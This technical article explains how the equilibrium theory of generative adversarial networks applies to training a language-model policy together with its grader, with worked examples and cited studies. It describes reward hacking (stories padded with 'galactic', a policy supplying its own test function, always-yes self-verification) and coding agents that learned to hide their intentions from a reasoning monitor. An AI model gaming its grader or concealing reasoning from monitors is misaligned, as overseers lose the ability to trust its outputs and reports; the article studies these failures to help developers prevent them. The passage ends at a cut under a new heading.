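# What the equilibrium theory of generative adversarial networks says about training a policy and its grader together

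## Generative adversarial networks and graders that learn during training

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One network, the generator, turns random noise into samples, such as photographs of faces. The other, the discriminator, receives a mix of real and generated photographs and estimates the probability that each is real. The discriminator learns to tell the two kinds apart, while the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator rates as likely to be real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who push each other to improve.

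Some developers of language models now use a related arrangement. In reinforcement learning, a language model called the policy writes answers, a second model called the grader gives each answer a score that serves as the reward, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a reward model fitted to human preferences, a verifier that checks correctness, or a model that writes rubrics. The grader usually stays fixed. In co-training, developers also update it during the run, on data that includes the policy's recent answers, so each model's training depends on how the other has changed.

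### The game between generator and discriminator

A single number, the value function, defines the game in the 2014 paper:

V(D, G) = E_real[log D(x)] + E_generated[log(1 − D(x))]

D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real. The first E is an average over real samples, and the second is an average over generated samples. V approaches its upper bound of zero when D is near 1 on real samples and near 0 on generated ones. The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it, so this is a minimax problem in which G minimises the maximum of V over D. The game is zero-sum because one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) says this version of the game is interesting mostly because it is easy to analyse.

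For a fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple formula. Let p_data(x) be the probability of x among real samples and p_G(x) its probability among generated ones. The contribution of x to V is p_data(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x)), and ordinary calculus puts the maximum at

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)).

Suppose the real photographs are half dogs and half cats, the generator's are 90% dogs and 10% cats, and the two sources don't otherwise differ. The optimal discriminator gives a dog photograph a score of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), about 0.36, and a cat photograph 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), about 0.83. Because cat photographs score higher, the generator's next update moves probability toward them.

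With the optimal discriminator substituted into V, the result depends only on the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that it equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions, which measures how far apart they are. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two distributions' Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences from their 50/50 blend. The KL divergence of p from q is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. So the generator's lowest possible value is −log 4, about −1.386, which it reaches only by reproducing the real distribution exactly. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 everywhere. In the example with dogs and cats, V is about −1.183, which is 0.203 above the minimum because of the missing cats.

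All of this assumes a discriminator that is already optimal for the current generator. Training one to that point before every generator update would take far too much computation and would overfit on a finite dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore alternated k gradient steps for the discriminator with one for the generator, using k = 1 in their experiments. Their convergence proof, however, assumes models of unlimited capacity, a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and small updates made directly to the generated distribution. Real training updates network weights instead, and the conference version of their paper states that the proofs do not apply in that case. Much of later GAN theory concerns what can happen when training departs from the proof's assumptions.

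### Reinforcement learning against a learned grader

The most common learned grader is a preference reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training fits a scoring function r so that the predicted probability of people preferring answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function. A one-point lead in score gives a predicted probability of about 73%.

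The policy then trains on those scores, for example with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the policy samples a group of answers (64 in that paper), and the grader scores every one. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 5, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The update makes the words of the last answer more likely and those of the other three less likely.

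The policy therefore learns only from comparisons between answers in the same group. If the grader's scores all drift upward by the same amount, the policy's incentives don't change. The policy also learns nothing from a prompt when all the answers in the group get the same score.

PPO, an older algorithm, also trains a "critic" alongside the policy, and the name means it could be mistaken for a grader. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), that critic estimates the reward the current policy can expect, while the reward model stays fixed and supplies a stationary objective. A run with a learning critic and a frozen reward model is not co-training, because the critic's output is only a baseline for the updates, not the reward.

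Reward hacking means raising a grader's score without raising the quality that the score is meant to measure. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a language model to write short stories, using a reward model fitted to human preferences between stories as the grader. Over 200 training steps the reward kept rising, while the score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In a second task, clinical counselling, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%.

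The standard brake is a KL penalty. Instead of the average score alone, training maximises

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where the reference is usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β sets the price of moving away from it. The penalty changes what the ideal policy looks like for a fixed grader. With β = 0, that policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer. With a positive β, it gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(score/β). At β = 0.5, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds by about 7.4. That is a strong push, but an answer that the reference model would produce once in a million tries stays rare unless its score is far ahead.

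Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that the penalty adds up every departure from the reference regardless of direction, so a small exploit such as a flattering tone can incur very little penalty. A larger β can suppress an exploit but also remove most of the benefit of training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a coding task in which the policy could pass by supplying its own test function. A heavier penalty suppressed this exploit, but it also left accuracy within three points of the untrained model.

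### Why developers retrain the grader

As a policy changes during training, it produces answers unlike those its reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Wang and colleagues call this distribution shift and treat it as a main trigger of reward hacking. *DeepSeekMath* gives the same reason for using an iterative version of GRPO, noting that the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. That version builds new training data for the reward model from the policy's samples, mixes in 10% of the older data, and continues training the reward model before training the policy again.

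Repairing the grader once, between runs, did not stop reward hacking when Baldo and colleagues tried it in the counselling task. They collected the exploits from one run, built about 15,000 new preference pairs that marked those exploits as worse, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. A fresh policy hacked the new model too, mostly through different behaviours. The test was limited because every "good" answer in the new pairs had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, which probably carried over some of the old model's biases. Even so, the result gives developers a reason to make corrections while the policy is training. Baldo and colleagues' own method does this without changing the reward model. Every five steps, another language model reads a sample of answers and can add a penalty for a newly noticed behaviour.

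Updating the grader also carries a risk. Wang and colleagues warn that if a policy and a grader adapt only to each other, with no outside judgement, they can end up with the same blind spots.

### Best responses and equilibria

When the policy and the grader both learn, the best policy is defined only relative to a particular grader. A toy game introduces the game theory terms for this. In the game, a policy can inflate its score by flattering the reader or by padding the answer, and the grader can penalise only one of these tricks at a time. The policy gains a point if its trick goes unpenalised and loses a point otherwise. The table gives the policy's payoff, and the grader's payoff is the negative of it.

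| | Grader penalises flattery | Grader penalises padding |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy flatters** | −1 | +1 |
| **Policy pads** | +1 | −1 |

This is a form of the game matching pennies. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán calls matching pennies the smallest game with no pure equilibrium.

A *best response* is the choice that serves a player best when the other player's choice is fixed. If the grader penalises flattery, the policy's best response is to pad its answers, and the grader's best response to that is to penalise padding.

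A *pure Nash equilibrium* is one policy and one grader such that neither can gain by changing alone. This game has none, because in every cell of the table one side does better by switching. Following these switches leads around all four cells and back to the start.

In a *mixed Nash equilibrium*, players may choose at random, and none can gain on average by changing strategy alone. If the grader penalises each trick half the time, flattery and padding both earn the policy zero on average, so the policy cannot gain by favouring either. If the policy uses each trick half the time, the grader cannot gain by penalising one more often than the other. These two strategies form the game's only equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one mixed equilibrium.

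Whether an equilibrium is pure or mixed depends partly on what one network can represent. A language model samples its answers, so one set of weights can produce flattering answers half the time and padded answers the other half. One grader could likewise apply half the penalty to each trick. With these options available, the 50/50 outcome is a pure equilibrium between a single policy and a single grader.

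In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, a leader commits first instead of choosing at the same time as the other player, knowing that the follower will see the commitment and best-respond. If the policy leads and commits to flattery, the grader penalises flattery and the policy gets −1. If the policy commits to flattering with probability p, the grader penalises whichever trick is more common and the policy gets −|2p − 1|, which reaches its maximum of zero at p = 1/2. So the policy loses nothing by going first in this game if it can mix, but it loses a full point if it must commit to one trick. Outside zero-sum games, leading can be an advantage. Garrido-Merchán works through a two-by-two game in which the leader earns 2 when both players move simultaneously and 3.5 when it can commit to a mixture.

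Read literally, the GAN objective has the generator move first, because minimising over G the maximum over D means choosing a generator knowing that the discriminator will respond as well as it can. Garrido-Merchán describes learning from human feedback in the opposite order, with the designer of the reward model committing first and the policy following. Gradient training can at most find local versions of these solutions, such as local minimax points, and the order of play affects which ones it finds.

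### Matching the parts

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the GAN setup almost literally to a policy and its grader. It trains a small "student" language model to imitate a larger "teacher" when only the teacher's text is available. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output for a score, and learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's. The student trains with GRPO, using that score as its reward. Chi and colleagues describe the student as both the generator and the policy, and the discriminator as a reward model that keeps learning.

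| GAN | Co-training of a language model |
|---|---|
| Generator | Policy |
| Discriminator | Grader |
| Random noise | The prompt and the randomness of sampling |
| Discriminator's output on a generated sample | Score used as the reward |
| Real data | Teacher or human answers, if the run has any |

The comparison with GANs is weakest in the last row. A GAN always has a target distribution, and a common question in GAN theory is whether the game is realizable, meaning that the generator can reproduce that target exactly. Many language-model runs have preferences or correctness judgements but no set of answers to match. How closely a run resembles a GAN depends on what its grader learns from, which determines the kind of loss the grader has.

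Text also blocks the gradient that image GANs use to train the generator. A generated image is a smooth function of the generator's weights, so the discriminator's gradient can pass back through the pixels and indicate how each one should change. A word is a discrete choice, so no gradient passes through it. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2014 that GANs "cannot model discrete data". Chi and colleagues get around this as reinforcement learning does, by treating the grader's score as a reward for whatever the policy sampled. The policy therefore gets a noisy measure of how good its own answers were and no direct information about answers it never tried. A flaw in the grader doesn't affect the policy until the policy samples an answer that triggers it.

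A policy also starts further along than a GAN's generator, which typically begins with random weights and produces static. The policy begins as a pretrained model that already writes fluent text, and reinforcement learning shifts probability among answers it can mostly produce already.

Finally, a KL penalty often keeps the policy close to the model it started from. A plain GAN has no such penalty, and its generator's loss depends only on the discriminator. The penalty adds a term to the policy's objective that does not depend on the grader, so the combined game is no longer exactly zero-sum, even where the scores alone would make it so. However, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration, and the iterative version of GRPO resets the reference model to the current policy at each round, so the policy can move far from its starting point over several rounds.

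GAN theory studies games between two networks that learn from each other. Some of these games have no pure equilibrium. Gradient training can make the players cycle through the same behaviours or make the generator produce only a few kinds of output (mode collapse). Computing the generator's gradient through several simulated future updates of the discriminator (unrolling) can bring training closer to a Stackelberg equilibrium. Whether each result holds for a language-model policy trained together with its grader depends on the result's assumptions and the evidence for it. A theorem applies wherever its assumptions hold, so they need to be checked against an actual training run. A pattern that researchers have observed only in image generators needs new experiments on language models.

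## Identify which game the two losses define

The two losses determine which GAN results apply to a training run. Developers call many different runs "adversarial" or "co-evolving", so those labels aren't enough to tell. To identify the game, one can write down what each model's updates increase, then check whether a change that helps one model always hurts the other.

The game is zero-sum if the policy's payoff u_P and the grader's payoff u_G add up to a constant. For finding Nash equilibria, it is enough that the sum becomes constant after adding to either player's payoff a term that player cannot influence, because such a term does not affect the player's choices. A KL penalty, for example, depends only on the policy, so adding the same amount to the grader's payoff cancels the penalty from the sum without changing how the grader learns. The penalty does shift the equilibria, but the results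 about zero-sum Nash equilibria still apply.

Whether the policy's and grader's objectives conflict depends mainly on what the grader is trained to do. Some graders learn to distinguish the policy's outputs from demonstrations, and others learn to predict quality labels. In some solver–verifier schemes, both models' rewards can rise together.

### Graders that tell the policy from demonstrations

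Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert from recordings. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, fits the expert's action in each recorded state. Small mistakes then lead the policy into states that the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger ones. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained a discriminator D(s, a) to tell the policy's pairs of state and action from the expert's, and used its output as the policy's cost. The two networks look for a saddle point of

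E_policy[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(policy),

where H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its actions are. The discriminator's updates raise this expression and the policy's updates lower it. The expert term doesn't depend on the policy, and the entropy term doesn't depend on the discriminator, so the whole contest is over E_policy[log D]. One player's gain there is exactly the other's loss.

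This is the GAN game with the labels swapped, since D is high on the policy's behaviour instead of the expert's. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that most modern implementations swap them back. Anyone combining code from two sources should check the sign of the reward, because the wrong sign trains the policy to be as easy to detect as possible.

With the best possible discriminator, the first two terms equal the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policy's and the expert's distributions of state–action pairs, up to a constant. The GAN argument therefore still applies, and without the entropy term the policy does best by matching the expert exactly. But the gradient estimator is different. Ho and Ermon's method doesn't differentiate through the environment, so the discriminator's gradient never reaches the policy directly. In each round they ran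 the policy, took a gradient step on the discriminator, and then updated the policy with TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each step can change the policy.

On a simulated humanoid, the method matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while behavioural cloning stayed below 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data on one simpler task, Reacher. The adversarial method also needed about as much interaction with the simulator as reinforcement learning had needed to produce the expert.

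Language models have an advantage over most image GANs here, because they can compute the exact probability of any text they write. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, worked out what happens when the discriminator has access to that probability, q(x). They replaced the usual discriminator with

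D(x) = m(x) / (m(x) + q(x)), where m(x) = exp(−c(x)) / Z.

Here c is a learned cost, and Z is a constant that makes the values of m sum to 1. The formula is the optimal discriminator from the 2014 GAN paper, with m in place of the real distribution. Training only has to learn m, and the best m is the real distribution, whatever the policy does. An ordinary discriminator's target changes with every policy update, and Finn and colleagues suggest that a fixed target could make training much more stable. They also proved that a GAN of this form is equivalent to a version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a cost function from an expert's behaviour.

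Their policy loss departs slightly from the zero-sum game, as most practical GANs do. The original generator loss, E[log(1 − D)], gives very little gradient when the discriminator easily spots generated samples. Practitioners therefore often minimise E[−log D] instead. Finn and colleagues add the two together, and the sum simplifies to

E[c(x)] + E[log q(x)] + log Z,

which is the expected cost minus the policy's entropy, plus a constant. This is also the KL-penalised objective of ordinary reinforcement learning, with −c as the reward, β = 1 and a uniform reference. It isn't the exact negative of the discriminator's loss. The two players still pull in opposite directions on every output of the policy, and an exact match with the demonstrations is still an equilibrium. Theorems that need the payoffs to cancel exactly don't automatically apply.

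Chi and colleagues' distillation scheme for language models has this structure. So does *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), which trains a critic to distinguish expert answers from a reasoning model's answers.

### Why labels about origin create a conflict

In actor-critic training, an actor chooses actions and a critic learns to predict the reward. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) explains where the conflict in a GAN comes from by describing the GAN as an unusual case of this setup. The actor paints an image, and the environment randomly shows either that image or a real one. The reward is 1 for a real image and 0 for the actor's.

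The actor's images can't change this reward. But the critic learns only from examples, so it assigns high value to features that real images tend to have. When the actor produces those features more often, the reward doesn't increase, and the critic lowers its estimate for them. In ordinary actor-critic training, the actor's choices do affect the reward. If the critic is right that an action is valuable, choosing it more often brings more reward, and the critic's estimate doesn't need to fall.

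The same reasoning separates graders trained on origin from graders trained on quality. Suppose a policy writes a flawless proof. When the grader is trained on origin, the proof is labeled "policy", and the grader learns to score it lower if the grader can find any difference between the proof and the expert's proofs. When the grader is trained on quality, the proof is labeled "correct", and the grader learns to score it higher.

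A dataset of demonstrations doesn't by itself determine which game the losses define. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from adversarial imitation but changes the labels, on the grounds that labelling all expert text positive and all policy text negative teaches the grader to recognise style. The policy's reasoning counts as positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and the negatives include expert solutions with errors deliberately added. Good answers from the policy can therefore earn positive labels, so the policy and grader are no longer in the constant conflict of a GAN.

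### Reward models refitted to quality labels

In the usual form of this design, the policy maximises its average score minus a KL penalty, and the grader minimises

−E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))],

where r is the grader's score and y⁺ is the answer with the better label. The grader's loss measures prediction error. It contains no term that rewards the grader for lowering the policy's average score.

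A grader can output the probability that an answer is correct, which the policy then receives as its reward. If the grader raises its score for a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.8, its log loss falls from 0.51 to 0.22 and the policy's reward rises by 0.2, so both gain. If it lowers its score for a wrong answer from 0.6 to 0.2, its loss falls from 0.92 to 0.22, but the policy's reward falls by 0.4. The game is general-sum because the two objectives align on correct answers and conflict on wrong answers that score too high. Iterative RLHF, which refits the reward model on fresh preferences between rounds of policy training, is also general-sum, with or without a steering term (the part of the policy's gradient that comes from its effect on the grader's next parameters).

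Once reward hacking begins, the balance between agreement and conflict can shift and make a run more like a GAN, even though nobody has changed either loss function. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) analyses what happens when the policy is already over-optimising its reward. Under certain local conditions, the ordinary policy update then also raises a joint objective that includes the reward model's loss. Alternating updates to the policy and reward model then approximate a minimax game, in which the policy moves toward answers that expose the reward model's errors and the reward model corrects them.

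### Cooper: refitting the grader with reliable labels

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this design on mathematics problems with known answers. The grader reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. In each training step, the policy first writes 16 solutions to each problem and learns from the grader's scores by GRPO. The grader then trains on one pair of solutions per problem, using the pairwise loss above.

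The labels come from Math-Verify, a program that extracts a final answer and compares it with the reference. Hong and colleagues measured its errors before relying on it. Of the 360 solutions it accepted, 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. But it accepted only 63% of the 549 correct solutions, because it often failed to parse answers in unusual formats. As a result, more than a quarter of the solutions it rejected were correct.

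Cooper therefore picks the better solution in each pair at random from those that Math-Verify accepts. An assistant model then rewrites that solution to reach a wrong answer, and the result becomes the worse solution if Math-Verify rejects it. A rejection doesn't guarantee that the answer is wrong, because Math-Verify also rejects many correct answers. But these errors can't have done much harm, because the grader's accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout training.

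Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with two other reward sources, Math-Verify itself and the same grader with frozen weights. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen grader | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

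(For the Qwen model with the frozen grader, the paper prints an average of 38.91%, but the five scores beside it average 29.2%.)

With the frozen grader, the Qwen policy's training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 while its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark collapsed. Under Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. This is strong evidence that refitting the grader prevented reward hacking in this setting. The case for having a learned grader here at all is weaker, since Cooper beat Math-Verify alone by only about half a point on each model.

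The result is also a little surprising given the grader's loss. The only policy solutions included in the loss are correct ones, and it pushes their scores up. Cooper never trains the grader on any of the policy's exploits labelled as wrong. The correction probably generalises from the rewritten solutions, which share much of the policy's style because they come from a model that started out identical to it.

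### Solvers and verifiers whose rewards rise together

Some developers train a model to solve problems and verify solutions at the same time. The names of these roles don't determine the game. For example, some provers in prover–verifier games earn reward for misleading the verifier. In other designs the two roles don't conflict, so training can fail in some ways that GANs don't.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained a single language model to write programs and to judge pairs of its own programs. The solver's reward is 1 if a program passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The verifier gives each program in the pair a score v from 0 to 1, and the tests supply the true value y, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. The verifier's reward is

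½ × the sum over both programs of (1 − |v − y|),

where a program contributes nothing if v is more than 0.2 away from y. Training maximises the solver's objective plus λ times the verifier's.

The verifier's score never enters the solver's reward, but the verifier's reward depends on what the solver writes, because some programs are easier to judge than others. If two programs are empty and the verifier scores both 0, it gets the full reward of 1. If one program is correct and the other is plausible but wrong, a verifier that scores both 1 gets only 0.5.

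Singh and colleagues call the resulting failure the "empty solution loop". The solver drifts toward empty or trivially wrong programs, and the verifier gets high rewards for rejecting them. Since each reward applies only to its own role, the verifier's reward can push the solver toward such programs only through the weights that the two roles share. The solver's own reward may do little to counter this, because it gives no learning signal when every program in a group fails.

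Their remedy is to train the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program. If the solver stops producing correct programs, the verifier's reward stops too. The cut-off at 0.2 prevents another failure, the "safe bet collapse", in which the verifier gives everything a score of 0.5. That score would otherwise guarantee a reward of 0.5, but the cut-off reduces the reward to zero.

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same budget of eight samples per problem, the full method raised first-attempt accuracy by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairing rule. Singh and colleagues give more direct evidence for the cut-off, since the solver's performance collapsed when they left it out of a variant that judges programs one at a time.

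*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied a run in which the shared model does supply its own reward. A separate model first turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, such as "contains exactly three bullet points". The policy writes an answer, and the same weights judge whether it meets each requirement. The reward is roughly the share of requirements that get a Yes.

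With θ for the shared weights, the objective is the average of r_θ(x, y) over answers y that the model itself writes. Its gradient has two parts:

E[r_θ(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)] + E[∇r_θ(x, y)].

The part with ∇log π_θ makes high-scoring answers more likely, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The part with ∇r_θ raises the scores of answers that the model already writes. Both increase the measured reward, but the model performs better only if its answers improve.

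Dash and colleagues call the failure "always-yes collapse". In a run without safeguards, accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. A weak verifier alone probably doesn't explain the drop. When they used a separate copy of the starting model as the verifier and didn't update it, accuracy was still 73.8% after 200 steps.

They stabilised the shared model in three ways. They took several verdicts on each requirement to reduce noise. They also trained the model's verdicts on labelled examples, some with known labels ("gold" examples) and some from the current run. Finally, they penalised Yes verdicts on answers that had failed at least one requirement. The measured effects after 100 steps were modest:

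| Safeguards | IFEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.9% |
| Gold labels, 3 verdicts, strong penalty | 74.8% |
| Gold labels, 3 verdicts, weaker penalty | 75.6% |
| The same, plus examples from the current run | 76.3% |
| The same, with 8 verdicts instead of 3 | 77.0% |

The collapse took place over 400 steps, so runs of 100 steps provide little evidence about long-term stability. Separate, larger verifiers that stayed fixed did much better, reaching 84.2% and 85.0% after 500 steps.

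Neither failure can happen in this form in a GAN. A discriminator that rates every sample as real has a high loss on the generated ones. A generator whose samples are easy to spot lowers the discriminator's loss but raises its own, so its updates push toward samples that are harder to spot.

### Outside anchors

All of these games need some information that neither model can change. In imitation, it comes from the demonstrations, which set where the policy should end up but also limit how good it can get. An accurate discriminator gives a low score even to an answer better than anything the expert would write, because that answer still differs from the expert's.

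Quality labels determine what the grader should learn on labelled answers. The source of the labels matters as much as their number. In Soft-SVeRL, the labels on examples from the current run come from the model's own majority verdicts, so only the gold examples provide outside judgement. The self-generated labels can make the verdicts more consistent but can also repeat the model's mistakes.

Tests can supply the reward for both models. In *STRIDE*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a separate verifier, and rewarded both only for agreement with the known final answer. The verifier comments on the solver's reasoning, and the solver uses the comments to try again from an earlier step. A misleading comment can waste a retry, but it can't earn the solver a reward for a wrong answer. Strictly, this verifier isn't a grader, because its score never becomes the solver's reward.

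Without an anchor, the losses can have optimal solutions unrelated to quality. In self-verification, answering Yes to everything earns the maximum reward whatever the policy writes, so it is a global optimum of the unanchored objective. It is also hard to leave under GRPO, because all answers then get the same score.

An anchor also protects only what it measures. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers added a monitor of coding agents' written reasoning to the training signal. The agents learned to leave their intentions out of the reasoning and kept exploiting the environment.

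### A procedure for classifying a new design

1. **Write out both objectives in full.** Set aside any term that only one player can influence, and look at what remains. The name of a method can mislead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) updates a policy and a reward model in turn, much as Cooper does. But after an initial fit to preferences, it trains the reward model on a pessimistic objective, meaning one that marks down answers the policy currently favours unless the data support them. That brings back a direct conflict which prediction error alone doesn't contain.

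2. **Ask what label a perfect answer from the policy would get.** If the label is "generated", the players conflict on every output and GAN theory is the natural starting point. If it is "correct" or "preferred", the game is general-sum, and any result that assumes a zero-sum game needs a separate argument.

3. **Look for a change that raises both rewards and lowers quality.** Extreme cases are the easiest to check: empty answers, the same score for everything, or a Yes to every question. Shared weights deserve particular attention, since they can link two models' behaviour even when neither one's score enters the other's reward.

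4. **Remove the outside data on paper.** Work out which policy and grader would then be optimal. If a constant score is among the solutions, the run depends entirely on its anchor, and the developer should check how much of the policy's current output the anchor covers.

5. **Test the answer on a real update.** Take a batch of the policy's outputs with trustworthy labels and score it before and after the grader trains. With a pairwise loss, measure the scores relative to a fixed set of other answers, because the overall level is arbitrary. A fall on good and bad outputs alike points to a GAN-like conflict. A rise on good outputs and a fall on bad ones is what a grader fitted to quality should produce, while a rise on both suggests inflation. Repeat the test later in the run, since over-optimisation can turn a mostly cooperative game into an adversarial one.

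## Check whether a stable pair of policy and grader can exist

Once a developer knows which game the losses define, they can check whether it has a stable outcome. The strictest kind is a pure Nash equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the grader can do better by changing alone. If the game has none, a run that seems to have settled has stopped at a pair where one of them still could, and lowering the learning rate won't fix that. Some of these games still have a stable outcome if the grader can randomise, or if the policy's gains only count after the grader has had a chance to respond. The policy may still be hacking the grader in that outcome.

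### When the policy can match its target

*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) gives the standard argument that a GAN has a pure equilibrium if it is realizable, meaning that its generator can match the target exactly. When the generator matches the target, a discriminator that gives everything the same score does as well as any other. Every generator gets the same payoff against that discriminator, so neither player can gain by changing.

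Few language-model runs meet the condition. A small student model may not be able to reproduce a larger teacher's answers. Even if a policy could match its demonstrations perfectly, a KL penalty would pull it away from them. Once the grader scores everything equally, the penalty is the only term left in the policy's objective, so the policy does best by returning to its reference model. The game may still have an equilibrium, but not one where the policy matches the demonstrations exactly and the grader scores everything equally.

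Farnia and Ozdaglar also point out that with a finite training set, a generator can match the data exactly only by memorising it. They consider that equilibrium of little interest for learning, and the regularisation in the best image GANs prevents it.

### When the policy falls short

Farnia and Ozdaglar's main theorem concerns a generator that can't spread its samples widely enough. The real data follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every direction, where σ is greater than 1. The generator computes Wz + u from standard normal noise z. It can choose any shift u, but a limit on W prevents it from stretching the noise by more than a factor of 1 in any direction. Under these assumptions they proved that three kinds of GAN have no pure Nash equilibrium:

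- **f-GANs**, a family that includes the original GAN, if the discriminator can be any function and the noise has as many dimensions as the data. The function f that defines the divergence must also satisfy a technical condition (t²f″(t) never decreases), which holds for the original GAN.
- **Second-order Wasserstein GANs**, which measure the squared distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. These have no local equilibrium either when the discriminator is a quadratic function.
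- **Ordinary Wasserstein GANs**, which use plain distance, if the data and the noise have one dimension.

In the one-dimensional Wasserstein case, the value of the game is the discriminator's average score on real samples minus its average score on generated ones. The discriminator can be any function whose slope stays between −1 and 1. Suppose the data follow N(0, 4), which has a standard deviation of 2, and the generator produces wz + u with |w| at most 1.

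The generator gets closest to the data at w = 1 and u = 0. Its samples are centred correctly but bunched too tightly, so real samples are more common in both tails. The best discriminator is therefore D(x) = |x|, which scores a sample by its distance from zero. The average of |x| is about 1.60 for the data and 0.80 for the generator, and the value is the difference, about 0.80.

The generator can lower that value by moving all its samples away from zero. The table shows what happens at w = 1 for different shifts, first with the discriminator held at |x| and then with the best discriminator for the shifted generator.

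| Shift u | Value against \|x\| | Value after the discriminator responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | −1.40 | 3.00 |

Against the fixed discriminator, a shift of 3 greatly improves the generator's score, although it moves the generator much further from the data. So the pair at u = 0 isn't an equilibrium. No other pair is either, because for every w and u, the generator has a best discriminator that is convex, like |x|, and rewards moving ever further out in at least one direction.

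The generator's gradient with respect to u is exactly zero at u = 0 because shifts to the left and right help equally. A developer who looked only at the size of the gradient would wrongly conclude that the generator could not lower its loss. Trained image GANs can also stop short of an equilibrium. When Farnia and Ozdaglar froze the discriminators of several such GANs, the generators' losses kept falling while their images got worse.

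The original GAN has the same problem in this example. The formula for the optimal discriminator gives a sample at 0 a score of 0.33 and a sample at 3 a score of 0.94. Samples near 3 are much more common in the data than in the generator's output, so the discriminator is right about the samples it has seen. But its score doesn't indicate how many samples the generator should move near 3.

A language-model grader could make a similar mistake. Suppose expert answers are long because they contain detail that the policy can't supply. A grader trained to tell expert answers from the policy's may learn to score longer answers higher, which separates them correctly as long as the policy's answers are short. The policy can then raise its score by padding, even past the expert's length, because the grader hasn't yet been trained on padded answers that long. Once it has, it can learn to penalise padding,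 but the policy still can't write the missing detail.

An equilibrium can exist even when the generator can't match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar reversed the example, using data from N(0, 0.25), which is narrower than standard normal noise, and a generator that can't shrink the noise. The generator again does best at w = 1 and u = 0, but the best discriminator is now −|x|, which rewards samples near zero. The value, which the generator tries to minimize, is about 0.40, and a shift of 3 would raise it to 2.60, so the generator stays. Neither generator can match its data, but the discriminator here rewards samples where the generator already is, whereas in the earlier example it rewards moving toward a place the generator can overshoot.

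When the grader is instead fitted to quality labels, the accurate grader and the best policy against it form a pure equilibrium if the grader can represent the true quality of every answer and the labels reflect that quality. No change to the grader can reduce its prediction error, whatever the policy writes, so the grader remains optimal when the policy changes. This follows from the definitions and doesn't require the policy to match anyone's answers. If the grader lacks the capacity to be accurate everywhere, its best fit depends on what the policy currently writes, and a pure equilibrium is no longer guaranteed.

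### Judging a move after the grader has responded

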